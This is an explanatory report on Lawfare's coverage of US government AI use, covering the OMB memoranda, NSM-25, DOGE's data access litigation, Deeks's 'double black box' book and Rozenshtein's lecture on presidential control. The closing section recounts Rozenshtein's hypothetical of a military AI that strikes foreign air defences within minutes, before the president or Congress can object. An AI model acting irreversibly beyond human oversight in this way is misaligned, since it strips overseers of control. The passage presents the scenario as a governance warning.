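# Lawfare's coverage of government use of AI and federal AI procurement

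## Lawfare and the federal rules on AI at the end of 2024

Lawfare is a free, non-profit American publication on the law and policy of national security. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. It publishes new articles every weekday and also produces several podcasts. Lawfare has its own editors and correspondents and relies on regular outside contributors, including academics, practising lawyers, journalists, and current and former officials. Since 2024 some of these writers have followed how federal agencies use and buy artificial intelligence, and who sets the rules for both.

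Four legal scholars recur in that coverage. Kevin Frazier is AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas and a senior editor at Lawfare, according to his Texas Law profile. He also co-hosts *Scaling Laws*, an AI policy podcast from Lawfare and the law school. Jessica Tillipman, who specializes in government contracts, is an associate dean at George Washington University Law School. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, is on leave from the University of Minnesota and now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to his Lawfare page. Cullen O'Keefe directs research at the Institute for Law & AI and, according to his Lawfare page, previously worked at OpenAI for four and a half years. These ties are relevant because Lawfare's later articles deal with the government's relations with Anthropic. Frazier has a looser tie to Anthropic through a group of scholars he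 founded, which advises AI companies, including Anthropic, on their internal governance.

### Orders, memoranda and contracts

A president directs the executive branch largely through executive orders, which typically state a policy and give officials tasks and deadlines. Agencies then get detailed instructions in memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies run.

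President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023. On 28 March 2024, OMB director Shalanda Young issued the agency's main response, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. The AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act had also directed OMB to give agencies guidance, so the memorandum had a basis in statute as well as in the order, which mattered when the order was revoked.

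An OMB memorandum binds agencies because they answer to the president, but it does not bind the companies that sell them software. In a footnote, Young wrote that M-24-10 governed only agencies' own use of AI and created no rights or obligations for the public. Under the memorandum, officials preparing for the compliance deadline could ask vendors to help "voluntarily", for instance by updating documentation or running tests. To require that help, an agency had to write it into the contract.

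Federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing, which includes standard clauses that contracting officers insert into certain kinds of contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), the main purchasing agency for the civilian government, negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. A new FAR clause or GSA contract term can therefore apply to many vendors at once, unlike a term that a single agency negotiates with one vendor.

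M-24-10 made little use of these mechanisms. Its pages on procurement recommended that agencies get documentation of a system's known limits, test the contractor's claims, and stop vendors from using federal data to train commercial products without permission. OMB went further on 24 September 2024 with M-24-18, a companion memorandum on buying AI whose requirements also applied to agencies. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-24-18 Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) describes the memorandum as containing new requirements on risk, performance and competition.

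### What M-24-10 required

The strictest rules in M-24-10 applied to AI that affected people's rights or safety. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation, and the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to critical services. AI was "safety-impacting" if it was used in decisions that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

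Such definitions leave a lot of room for argument, so Young attached two long lists of purposes that agencies had to presume were covered. They include controlling electrical grids, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum claims, screening job applicants and deciding eligibility for benefits. AI used for a listed purpose only had to "control or significantly influence" the outcome, a looser test than the definition's. An agency could rebut the presumption, typically by showing that the output was not a principal basis for any decision or action. Only its Chief AI Officer, a post that every agency had to fill within 60 days, could make that finding, which required a documented risk assessment and a report to OMB.

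An agency that wanted software to flag suspicious benefit claims would have started with an impact assessment, because fraud detection is on the rights list. Staff had to write down the software's purpose, its expected benefit (with numbers where possible), the ways it might fail, and the people it would affect most. They also had to document where the data came from and whether it suited the task. If the vendor would not provide the data, the agency needed at least an adequate description of it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not to use the software.

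M-24-10 then required agencies to test the system in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. Because agencies often cannot see inside a commercial product, they could query the system and study its answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. After the tests, a reviewer who had not been directly involved in developing the system had to examine the assessment and the results in an "independent evaluation". The reviewer could be, and usually would be, a colleague from the same agency.

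Once the software was running, the agency had to watch for falling performance and repeat the real-world testing at least once a year and after any significant change. It had to train the people who acted on the output and decide which actions needed additional human oversight. Because the software affected rights, the agency also had to look for significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups, consult affected communities, and notify people when the AI contributed to a decision against them. Where practicable, it had to offer human review on appeal. It did not have to offer an opt-out, because M-24-10 exempted tools used solely against fraud.

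An agency had to meet these requirements by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system. OMB could grant a single extension of up to a year. The agency's Chief AI Officer could also waive a particular requirement after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk to rights or safety or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Officers had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it was still valid, and publish a summary where the law allowed.

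The Chief AI Officer was responsible for promoting AI inside the agency and could also decide that a system fell outside the strict rules, waive those rules, and carry out the independent evaluation. OMB received reports, but M-24-10 gave no outside body a veto and created no right to sue for people harmed by a breach.

### The 2024 inventory

Agencies also had to list their uses of AI. This requirement predates M-24-10. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) traces it to Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in 2020. For 2024, 37 agencies publicly reported 1,757 uses. The previous year's total was 710 according to FedScoop and 757 according to MeriTalk, both government technology news outlets.

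Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, read this as a doubling of AI use. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025) reported that four departments (Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security and Interior) accounted for half of the total, and that about 46% of uses were internal work such as finance, personnel and IT. The Veterans Benefits Administration used AI to spot fraudulent changes to the bank details for veterans' payments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it to speed up investigations of multistate food poisoning outbreaks. The Patent and Trademark Office used it to help examiners find earlier documents relevant to an application.

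The doubling probably overstates the growth somewhat. M-24-10 covered independent regulatory agencies that the earlier executive order had left out, so some of the new entries may be old systems. On the other hand, the inventory mostly covers civilian government, because the Defense Department did not have to itemise its uses and the intelligence agencies were exempt.

About 13% of the listed uses, 227 by MeriTalk's count, could affect rights or safety. Martorana reported that by 16 December, two weeks after the deadline, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appeals or opting out. Lawfare's *Using AI to Improve the Government* (Frazier, 2025) therefore needs a correction. It summarised the M-24-10 procedure and added that the Government Accountability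 Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found "a perfect record of compliance" in 2024. Whatever requirements that audit covered, agencies had not fully complied with the M-24-10 safeguards.

The remaining agencies may still have followed the rules, since OMB had granted some extensions, waivers were possible, and the inventory may include systems that were not yet in operation. But roughly one sensitive use in five had no finished assessment when M-24-10 called for one. Frazier conceded only that the obligations might seem onerous, but suggested that a more streamlined system could speed up adoption and still prevent uses that endanger the public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, could set up a testing facility where specialists would evaluate AI applications. The December figures give that proposal some support, though they do not show whether the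 procedure itself or a lack of staff caused the delays.

### The separate track for national security

M-24-10 did not apply to AI in national security systems. The law firm Covington summarises these as information systems used in intelligence, codebreaking, military command or weapons, and systems that hold classified information. Biden issued a separate memorandum for them, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. The working rules were in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*.

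The framework went further than M-24-10 by banning some uses of AI outright. Covington points out that the civilian memoranda contained no absolute bans. Under the framework, agencies could not use AI to make the final decision on a person's immigration status or to track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights. They also could not remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Some of the prohibitions were weaker than they appear. One forbade agencies to "unlawfully suppress or burden" free speech, which was already illegal. Because the tracking ban said "solely," an agency could avoid it by naming a second reason.

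The category below banned uses was "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Examples included labelling someone a suspected terrorist, if the label could affect that person's liberty or job, and relying on AI alone to produce finished intelligence analysis. The safeguards resembled those in M-24-10: a risk assessment, realistic testing, an evaluation by someone outside the development team, and monitoring.

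The larger difference was in public disclosure. Agencies reported their high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser, but the framework did not require them to publish the list. According to the copy in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a waiver could last a year and the Chief AI Officer could renew it. The Defense Department and the intelligence community had to publish only the number of waivers, not which safeguards they had waived or for which systems.

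### Lawfare's article on NSM-25

A month later, Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024) went through the memorandum section by section in Lawfare, in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*. The article's biographical note discloses that Parrish and Thomas were law students and Omid Ghaffari-Tabrizi was head of federal civilian policy at Google. They presented NSM-25 as the military and intelligence counterpart of M-24-10, so that the two together covered the whole government.

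According to the article, the memorandum required agencies to give up "individual bespoke tools" in favour of general-purpose systems that several agencies could share. Agencies had to combine some of their research and purchasing, speed up procurement, appoint Chief AI Officers, keep yearly inventories of high-impact AI and protect whistleblowers. They also had to consider amendments to the FAR. This may be the most important item in the article for this report, because amending the FAR is one of the few ways to turn a policy for agencies into a duty for all their contractors.

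Companies faced much weaker requirements. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would test the most advanced models before release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, but developers could decline. Foreign investors in AI firms could expect closer scrutiny of deals that might expose sensitive technical information.

Parrish and colleagues also noticed that NSM-25 defined "AI safety" and "AI security" but not "AI trustworthiness", which left each agency to set its own minimum standard. They are less reliable on the framework, which they describe as offering "high-level recommendations", when its text prohibits some uses and says that agencies "shall" follow the minimum practices for others. They also write that agencies would justify high-risk AI through a waiver programme, but in the framework a waiver excuses an agency from a safeguard that would otherwise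 apply.

The article reports that ITI, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the prominent role for the AI Safety Institute, while the American Civil Liberties Union objected that national security agencies were being "left to police themselves". The reporting rules give the ACLU's objection considerable support, since nearly every report the framework required went to someone inside the executive branch.

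### January 2025

The framework gave agencies 180 days to begin following its minimum practices, a deadline that fell in late April 2025, after Biden had left office. Donald Trump had promised during the campaign to rescind Executive Order 14110, and did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the stated policy. It told officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18.

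None of this cancelled M-24-10 immediately. A memorandum stays in force until OMB withdraws or replaces it. The two statutes behind M-24-10 were also unchanged, so the new administration could rewrite the guidance but still had to have some. After the election, Covington had suggested that there might be some continuity, because Trump's first administration had also set principles for agencies' use of AI. The old rules continued to bind agencies until M-25-21 and M-25-22 replaced them in April 2025. NSM-25 remained in place until NSPM-11 replaced it in June 2026.

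## DOGE and the new White House memoranda, 2025

M-24-10 was still in force when a new part of the government began using AI with little sign of following the memo's safeguards. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14158, which created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk fronted in its first months. The order set up a central DOGE office and required agencies to form DOGE teams of at least four employees each. Nover wrote in *Elon Musk's government takeover is powered by AI* that within weeks, DOGE staff at the Education Department had reportedly fed sensitive data, including personal details from student loans, into an AI system. A department spokesperson replied that "nothing inappropriate or nefarious" was going on.

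### Frazier's Privacy Act argument

Frazier disagreed in his February 2025 Lawfare article. He accepted the aim and thought AI could help the department spot failing schools early or learn which grants work, but he argued that DOGE was probably breaking the Privacy Act of 1974. The Act forbids an agency to disclose a record about someone to any person or other agency without the subject's consent, unless one of a dozen exceptions applies. Frazier therefore had to show that the data were records, that entering them into an AI system disclosed them, and that no exception applied.

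A record is any item of information about an individual that an agency maintains, so a borrower's loan file clearly qualifies.

Disclosure is harder to establish. Courts have held that giving someone access to a record counts as disclosure, so Frazier reasoned that the company running the AI system had received the department's records, though he did not know which company it was. If DOGE was running the model on government computers, there might be no outside recipient, and Frazier conceded that this would be a closer question. His fallback argument was that DOGE's own staff had gained access to the records, which was probably a disclosure in itself. That argument supports the same conclusion but does not depend on AI, because it would apply equally if DOGE staff had opened the files in a spreadsheet.

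Frazier then considered the three exceptions that agencies use most. One covers disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which was not relevant to the case. Another covers "routine uses" that the agency has announced in a published notice. Frazier pointed out that the notice must come from the Education Department, but he did not check whether any of its existing notices applied. The third covers officers and employees of the agency who need the record for their work. Frazier dismissed it in one sentence, saying that DOGE's members were not employees of the department.

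He was also pessimistic about remedies. The Act allows civil suits only in limited circumstances, which left misdemeanour charges and fines of up to $5,000. Unions and other groups instead sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review what agencies do. They relied on essentially the same theory as Frazier's fallback argument and asked judges to cut off DOGE's access.

### What the courts decided

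The claim about employees was the weakest part of the argument. The Education Department, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had each staffed a DOGE team with what they described as their own employees. In the case against all three, Judge Deborah Boardman and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, in *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent* (2025), both assumed without deciding that this was true. The dispute moved to the other half of the exception, whether DOGE's staff needed the records.

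Judge Boardman thought the government had not adequately explained why DOGE needed the data, Fortune (2025) reported, and she blocked access in March 2025. An appeals court panel overturned her order 2–1 on 12 August. Judge Richardson reasoned that someone whose job is to make an agency more efficient probably needs broad access to its information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Early Block on DOGE Access to Data Vacated by Appeals Court*. Judge King dissented, calling the access "apparently unnecessary" (Education Week, 2025).

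Much of the panel's opinion concerned how to calculate the plaintiffs' chance of winning. They had to win on several separate issues, and Richardson multiplied their chances on each to get their overall chance. A plaintiff with a 75% chance on each of five issues would have about a 24% chance of winning the case.

A similar case involved the Social Security Administration, which holds bank, tax and medical details on nearly everyone in the country. Judge Ellen Hollander blocked DOGE's access there too. Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* reports that the full Fourth Circuit at first left the block in place, and that King wrote that the record showed no need for such access. The Supreme Court then suspended Hollander's order during the appeal, so that DOGE's team could see the records "in order for those members to do their work". Such a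 stay does not decide whether the access was lawful, though the panel in the Education case treated it as guidance.

On 10 April 2026, the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit threw out Hollander's order by nine votes to six in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). Judge Toby Heytens's lead opinion rested on the plaintiffs' failure to show that they would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). But a different majority of nine judges also held that the plaintiffs had the right to sue, and rejected Richardson's multiplication.

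The government had argued that it could not matter which of an agency's employees saw a file. Heytens responded with the example of a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor. The patient has good reason to object even though both work in the same office. The example gives Frazier's argument some support, since it means that employment alone does not determine who may see a record. That support is limited because Heytens was assuming for the sake of argument that DOGE lacked authority to see the data, a question the court did not decide.

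In a January 2026 filing, the government conceded that DOGE associates may have improperly accessed Social Security data, according to GovExec's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026). Heytens called the admissions "alarming" but left them to the district court because the appeal was based on the earlier record, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appellate Judges Trade Barbs Over Supreme Court Emergency Docket*. That case continues. On 26 June 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), Hollander refused to rescind or suspend an April order that the government had challenged. The Education Department case also went back to its trial court, without an injunction, after the Fourth Circuit declined to rehear it, according to Mealey's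 *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026).

These appeals therefore left open whether DOGE broke the Privacy Act. They also did not test Frazier's most distinctive claim. Both lawsuits challenged DOGE's access to the data, so the judges did not need to decide whether typing a record into an AI system discloses it.

### DOGE's other uses of AI

Lawfare also carried an episode of the Brookings podcast *TechTank* in which Darrell West interviewed Middlebury College professor Allison Stanger. In the episode notes, Turner Lee and West write that staff were reportedly using AI to analyse agencies' operations, monitor communications and look for programmes to cut, to meet Musk's goal of saving $1 trillion. They add that DOGE had copied some government data to unauthorised servers and was merging agencies' databases. Merging databases makes the Privacy Act problem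 larger, because when people give information to one agency for one purpose, another agency can use it for something else.

*100 Days of DOGE*, published by Tech Policy Press, found that it was still unclear how DOGE was using federal data with AI models. Campaign groups had filed freedom-of-information requests to find out.

### The two April memoranda

On 3 April 2025 OMB's new director, Russell Vought, replaced both of the Biden administration's memoranda on civilian AI. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), governs how agencies use AI. In it, Vought told agencies to be "forward-leaning and pro-innovation" and gave the larger ones 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI.

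The new memoranda kept much of the old structure. Every agency still needs a Chief AI Officer, and all but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies still publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The memoranda merged the old "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, high-impact AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Vought attached a list of 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact.

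An important change to that list narrows which uses are presumed to fall under the strict rules. Under M-24-10, the presumption covered AI used for a listed purpose if it significantly influenced the outcome. Under M-25-21, it applies only if the AI is "a principal basis" for the decision. The presumption is also easier to rebut. Previously, only the Chief AI Officer could rule out a listed use. Now another suitable official can do so by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing, though the Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision and the agency must normally publish a summary. M-25-21 does warn that a system can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision.

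The memorandum also drops some of M-24-10's protections for individuals. Agencies no longer have to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them, or check specifically for gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. However, the impact assessment must still cover plans to deal with unlawful discrimination.

Its safeguards do not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system. Small, short pilot projects are also exempt if the Chief AI Officer has certified them. People affected by a pilot should be able to opt out "when possible".

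*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) covers purchasing and focuses particularly on vendor lock-in, where an agency cannot easily leave a supplier because its data or software will not work elsewhere. Contracts must therefore address matters such as moving data and models to a new vendor, rights to code, and transparent pricing. They must also permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent, which M-24-10 had only recommended. Agencies should "maximize" their use of American AI, but M-25-22 sets no quota and no standard for how American a product must be. The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts renewed after that date. They exclude intelligence agencies and ordinary commercial products that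 contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

### A benefits tool under the new rules

Suppose a housing agency wants software that scores applications for rent assistance and recommends approval or refusal. Deciding requests for benefits is on Vought's list, so the agency should expect the tool to be high-impact and, where practicable, say so when it invites bids. A team from different offices lists the likely risks. The agency then tests the competing products as far as it can, and any independent evaluation uses data the vendors have not seen. The contract has to let the agency keep testing after the purchase.

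Staff then write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, how it compares with the existing process, the data that went into it, its cost, and its possible effects on applicants' privacy and civil rights. A colleague who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official then signs to accept the risk. The signature is a useful addition because it makes that person answerable for the decision.

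Once the tool is running, the agency must still provide monitoring, training and human oversight, much as before, and should ask applicants and staff for feedback where appropriate. A family refused assistance should get a prompt human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The agency can use its existing appeals process for this. If it cannot meet these requirements, it must switch the tool off.

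The agency could avoid that in three ways. It could run the tool as a pilot in one city, its Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement, or an official could conclude that caseworkers make the decisions themselves, so that the score is not a principal basis for any decision and none of the minimum practices apply.

### Government by AI, or continuity

A week after the memoranda, Frazier (2025) argued in *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI* that Biden had introduced government "with" AI, while Trump wanted government "by" AI. Agencies had been experimenting with AI under procedural safeguards, but Frazier wrote that they would now use it by default, with Chief AI Officers pushing adoption and few procedures to slow it.

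Frazier saw three possible futures. In the best, agencies would both adopt AI and follow the safeguards, and the public would get faster decisions and better services. In the second, agencies would rush systems out and overuse waivers. He thought DOGE's conduct already pointed that way, citing a Reuters report that its AI tools had searched staff messages at at least one agency for criticism of the president. In the third, some agencies would be careful and others would not.

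Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same documents. The memos kept the Chief AI Officers, governance boards, inventories, risk assessments and waivers, and the article found the continuity "more striking than the change".

M-25-21 leaves the waiver rules almost unchanged. It keeps M-24-10's grounds for a waiver, along with the reports to OMB, the yearly recertification and the public summaries. Frazier called the new waivers year-long and renewable, which is a fair summary, though M-25-21 sets no expiry date. M-24-10 had already made publication mandatory, though Brookings described this requirement as new. The new rules are stricter in one respect, because M-25-21 has no equivalent to M-24-10's one-year extensions, which OMB had granted for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use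 Cases in 2024*.

The administration itself emphasized the change from earlier policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* contrasted its "forward-leaning" approach with the previous administration's "risk-averse" one, and recast Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". In a White House statement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption on needless bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. Some of the fact sheet's examples do not fit that account well. One is the AI that helps steer a NASA rover across Mars, where the rover landed in 2021, four years before the memoranda.

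Brookings has the better reading of the text. M-25-21 does not require an agency to hand any decision to AI, and "government by AI" describes the administration's ambitions more than its rules. But Brookings paid little attention to the narrower test for listed uses, where the difference has shown up. Brookings also warned that the new purchasing rules would depend on contract terms, and GSA issued its own AI contract clause only around the start of October 2026 (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

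### The evidence from 2026

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up 105% from the 1,757 first reported for 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller increase, probably because late entries had raised the 2024 total. Schneier on Security's *AI and Civil Service Purges* put the Biden administration's disclosures at more than 2,000. Actual growth was lower than even 70%. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects that it had previously left out. Most of the government's entries were still pilots or not yet in use.

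Frazier's hopeful scenario has some support. FedScoop quoted an OMB official as saying that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. This is evidence of adoption, but Frazier's test was whether the public got better services.

There is less evidence on the safeguards. The deadline for the minimum practices was 3 April 2026. (Brookings misdated the memoranda and so gave 15 April.) *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally by AI Analytics, found that for each of the main safeguards, about seven in ten agencies had stated nothing. A blank entry does not prove that an agency skipped the work, and some of these agencies may have had no high-impact systems, so the tally is a poor substitute for the completion rates that Martorana published for December 2024. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden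 administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had disclosed less about its risk management than the year before.

Frazier expected waivers to be the weak point. In *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB told agencies to report their waivers, but FedScoop's detailed account of the results doesn't give a total. A total may not reveal much anyway, because an agency needs no waiver for a system it has decided is not high-impact.

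Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. These made up 12% of the inventory, down from about 16% in the equivalent categories for 2024, although NASA's research projects account for part of the fall. Agencies presumed another 110 uses were high-impact but then decided they were not. Many explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, according to Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who studied the inventory. She considers the definition "extremely narrow". Several agencies revised their entries around the April deadline, and some removed the high-impact label.

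OPM, the government's personnel office, turned this reasoning into general advice in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes guidance that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, even though hiring and pre-employment screening are on Vought's list. OPM argues that an official who independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work supplies the real justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can have a large effect on who gets hired and still not be subject to the safeguards.

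OPM's position is defensible only if the official has time to do the review. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because staff and contract cuts had left too few people. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also reports his view that AI agents should have minimal privileges, and should run without a person only where the agency has strong risk management and a well-protected network. Rojas was talking mainly about IT and security, and one official's remarks are not department policy. But if other offices are also too short of people to review the AI's output independently, that output becomes the principal basis for the decision, and the safeguards should apply despite OPM's exemption.

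At the same event, a Customs and Border Protection adviser defended human review. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* also found that the scale and pace of adoption varied significantly between agencies. So far, Frazier's third scenario, the uneven one, fits best. His second was partly right that safeguards would give way to speed. He focused on waivers, but agencies could avoid the safeguards more easily through the definition of high-impact AI.

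## Intelligence agencies, secrecy and presidential control, 2025 to 2026

Intelligence agencies fall outside both the public inventory of AI uses and the safeguards in M-25-21. Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who was deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council in 2021–22, wrote a book about how to oversee AI in those conditions. Lawfare covered the book twice in July 2025. Deeks discussed it with Rozenshtein in a podcast episode, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). Faiza Patel, who co-directs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed it nine days later in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025).

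### What each box hides

The outer box is official secrecy. Agencies classify their work to hide it from adversaries, but this also hides it from the public and much of the government. Deeks gave the example of a Justice Department lawyer who is cleared for a case about nuclear secrets but not for a counterterrorism operation.

The inner box is the AI system. A neural network uses a huge number of numerical settings to turn data into a prediction, and what it has learned is spread across them. Rozenshtein gave the example of a system that labels someone in drone footage a terrorist, and said that nobody can find the one setting responsible. Some researchers are trying to make such systems explainable, but Deeks doubted that this would solve the problem soon. As she understood it, systems tend to become less effective as they become easier to explain, and an explanation that sounds sensible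 may not be the real reason for the output. Rozenshtein objected that people also invent reasons for what they did. Deeks agreed, but said that Congress can keep questioning a Treasury secretary whose answers seem unreasonable, which might be harder with a machine.

Suppose an FBI tool searches travel, payment and phone records and flags a graduate student in Chicago as a possible foreign agent. To wiretap the student, Justice Department lawyers must convince the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, that there is probable cause, so they need to know what the flag is based on. Deeks expects government lawyers to have trouble tracing the data behind such tools, especially when a contractor trained them. Agencies buy many of these tools from private companies, so the lawyers may not get involved until a tool is in use.

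The judge can demand more, and Deeks thinks this court's judges know surveillance well enough to ask good questions, but those questions may have no good answer. The FBI might be able to show that most of the tool's past flags were correct. That would be useful, but the judge still would not know whether this flag was based on a suspicious payment or on the student's nationality.

If the wiretap turns out to be a mistake, an inspector general has to work out who was at fault, when the analyst can blame the score and the contractor can blame the analyst. Members of Congress may never learn that AI was involved, so they would have no reason to investigate. If the target is a foreigner overseas, a judge may never see the flag, because Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government monitor foreigners abroad without individual court orders. According to Patel, the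 government targeted nearly 300,000 people this way in 2024, and the surveillance includes their communications with Americans.

### Deeks's remedies and Patel's doubts

Deeks expects little from the courts and directs most of her proposals to Congress. The main one borrows from the law on covert action, under which the president must personally approve an operation and notify Congress. She would require the same for high-risk AI, after agencies and their lawyers had made recommendations. She would also keep AI out of nuclear command and control, create a joint congressional committee on AI, and possibly set up an expert oversight board. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that preceded the book, Deeks also named foreign allies as a possible check, because they often know something about the tools American forces use and the United States needs their cooperation.

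Rozenshtein pointed out that a presidential signature addresses only government secrecy (the outer box), not the opacity of the AI itself (the inner box). Deeks agreed that it would probably not make the AI more transparent directly. But officials who expect questions from Congress have a reason to choose systems that give some explanation for their outputs, and Congress can cut off money for a system until its accuracy improves.

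Patel raised the more practical objection that a covert operation is a single event that someone can report, while AI that supports battlefield command may run around the clock. Congress would have to decide which of the AI's outputs to hear about, and members may lack the expertise to judge them. The student in Chicago illustrates another gap. On the podcast, Deeks described high-risk AI as mainly tools that can kill people or lead to their detention, so a tool that only suggests whom to wiretap might not qualify.

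Patel also doubted that the surveillance court would ask for training data and error rates unless Congress required it to. She was not optimistic about Deeks's call for "radical transparency" from the agencies. She suggested building on NSM-25's yearly inventories, which the agencies could review for declassification or publish in summary form. Congress could require this.

Deeks and Patel disagreed most about whether technology companies could check the government. Deeks thought they might, while Patel thought firms pressing for more AI in national security would do little to restrain it. Patel's view was too sweeping, since Anthropic later refused to drop two contractual limits on the military's use of its models. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, so such a refusal can harm a firm.

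### The unitary artificial executive

Deeks was concerned that outsiders cannot see into the executive branch. Rozenshtein warned that AI could let one person run all of it in an October 2025 lecture that Lawfare published, *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025).

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in "a President". Supporters of the unitary executive theory infer that the president must control everyone who exercises that power, mainly by being free to dismiss them. The rival view, called executive pluralism in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, is that Congress may shield some officials and agencies from presidential direction. The Supreme Court has moved towards the unitary view. Only Justice Antonin Scalia defended it in 1988, in a dissent, but by 2020 a majority of the justices supported it.

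Four of Rozenshtein's five mechanisms expand what a president can do. AI-driven attacks on power grids or banks could keep the country in a near-permanent emergency, and courts usually defer to the president in emergencies. Officials used to choose which violations of a law to pursue because they lacked staff, but automated enforcement could catch every one, such as every visa overstay. The result would be harsher than Congress intended, because Congress set penalties assuming that most minor offences would go unpunished. A president could also flood the public with personalised messages, since the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. The fourth mechanism is Deeks's double black box, with the added problem that AI can finish an operation before anyone can object.

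The fifth mechanism concerns control over the government. No president can know what all of the executive branch's nearly 3 million workers are doing. Rozenshtein imagines "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies could use it to check every memo for agreement with the president, even on matters the president had never considered, such as guidance on organic food labels. Staff would occasionally show the president a few of its decisions to keep it accurate.

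Rozenshtein concludes that the real limit on presidential power "has always been practical, not constitutional", and that AI is removing it. This is too strong. The lecture itself cites *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, and much of the practical resistance to presidents has legal causes. Civil servants can resist a president partly because statutes protect their jobs. AI would not remove those protections, though it could help a president identify reluctant officials or do without them.

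His main scenario for the fourth mechanism also fits poorly with the fifth. At 3:47 a.m. a military AI system detects a foreign probe of the electrical grid, and within three minutes it disables the attacker's air defences under authority that officials delegated in advance. Congress has seriously lost control, but the president, who learns of the strike at breakfast, has lost control too.

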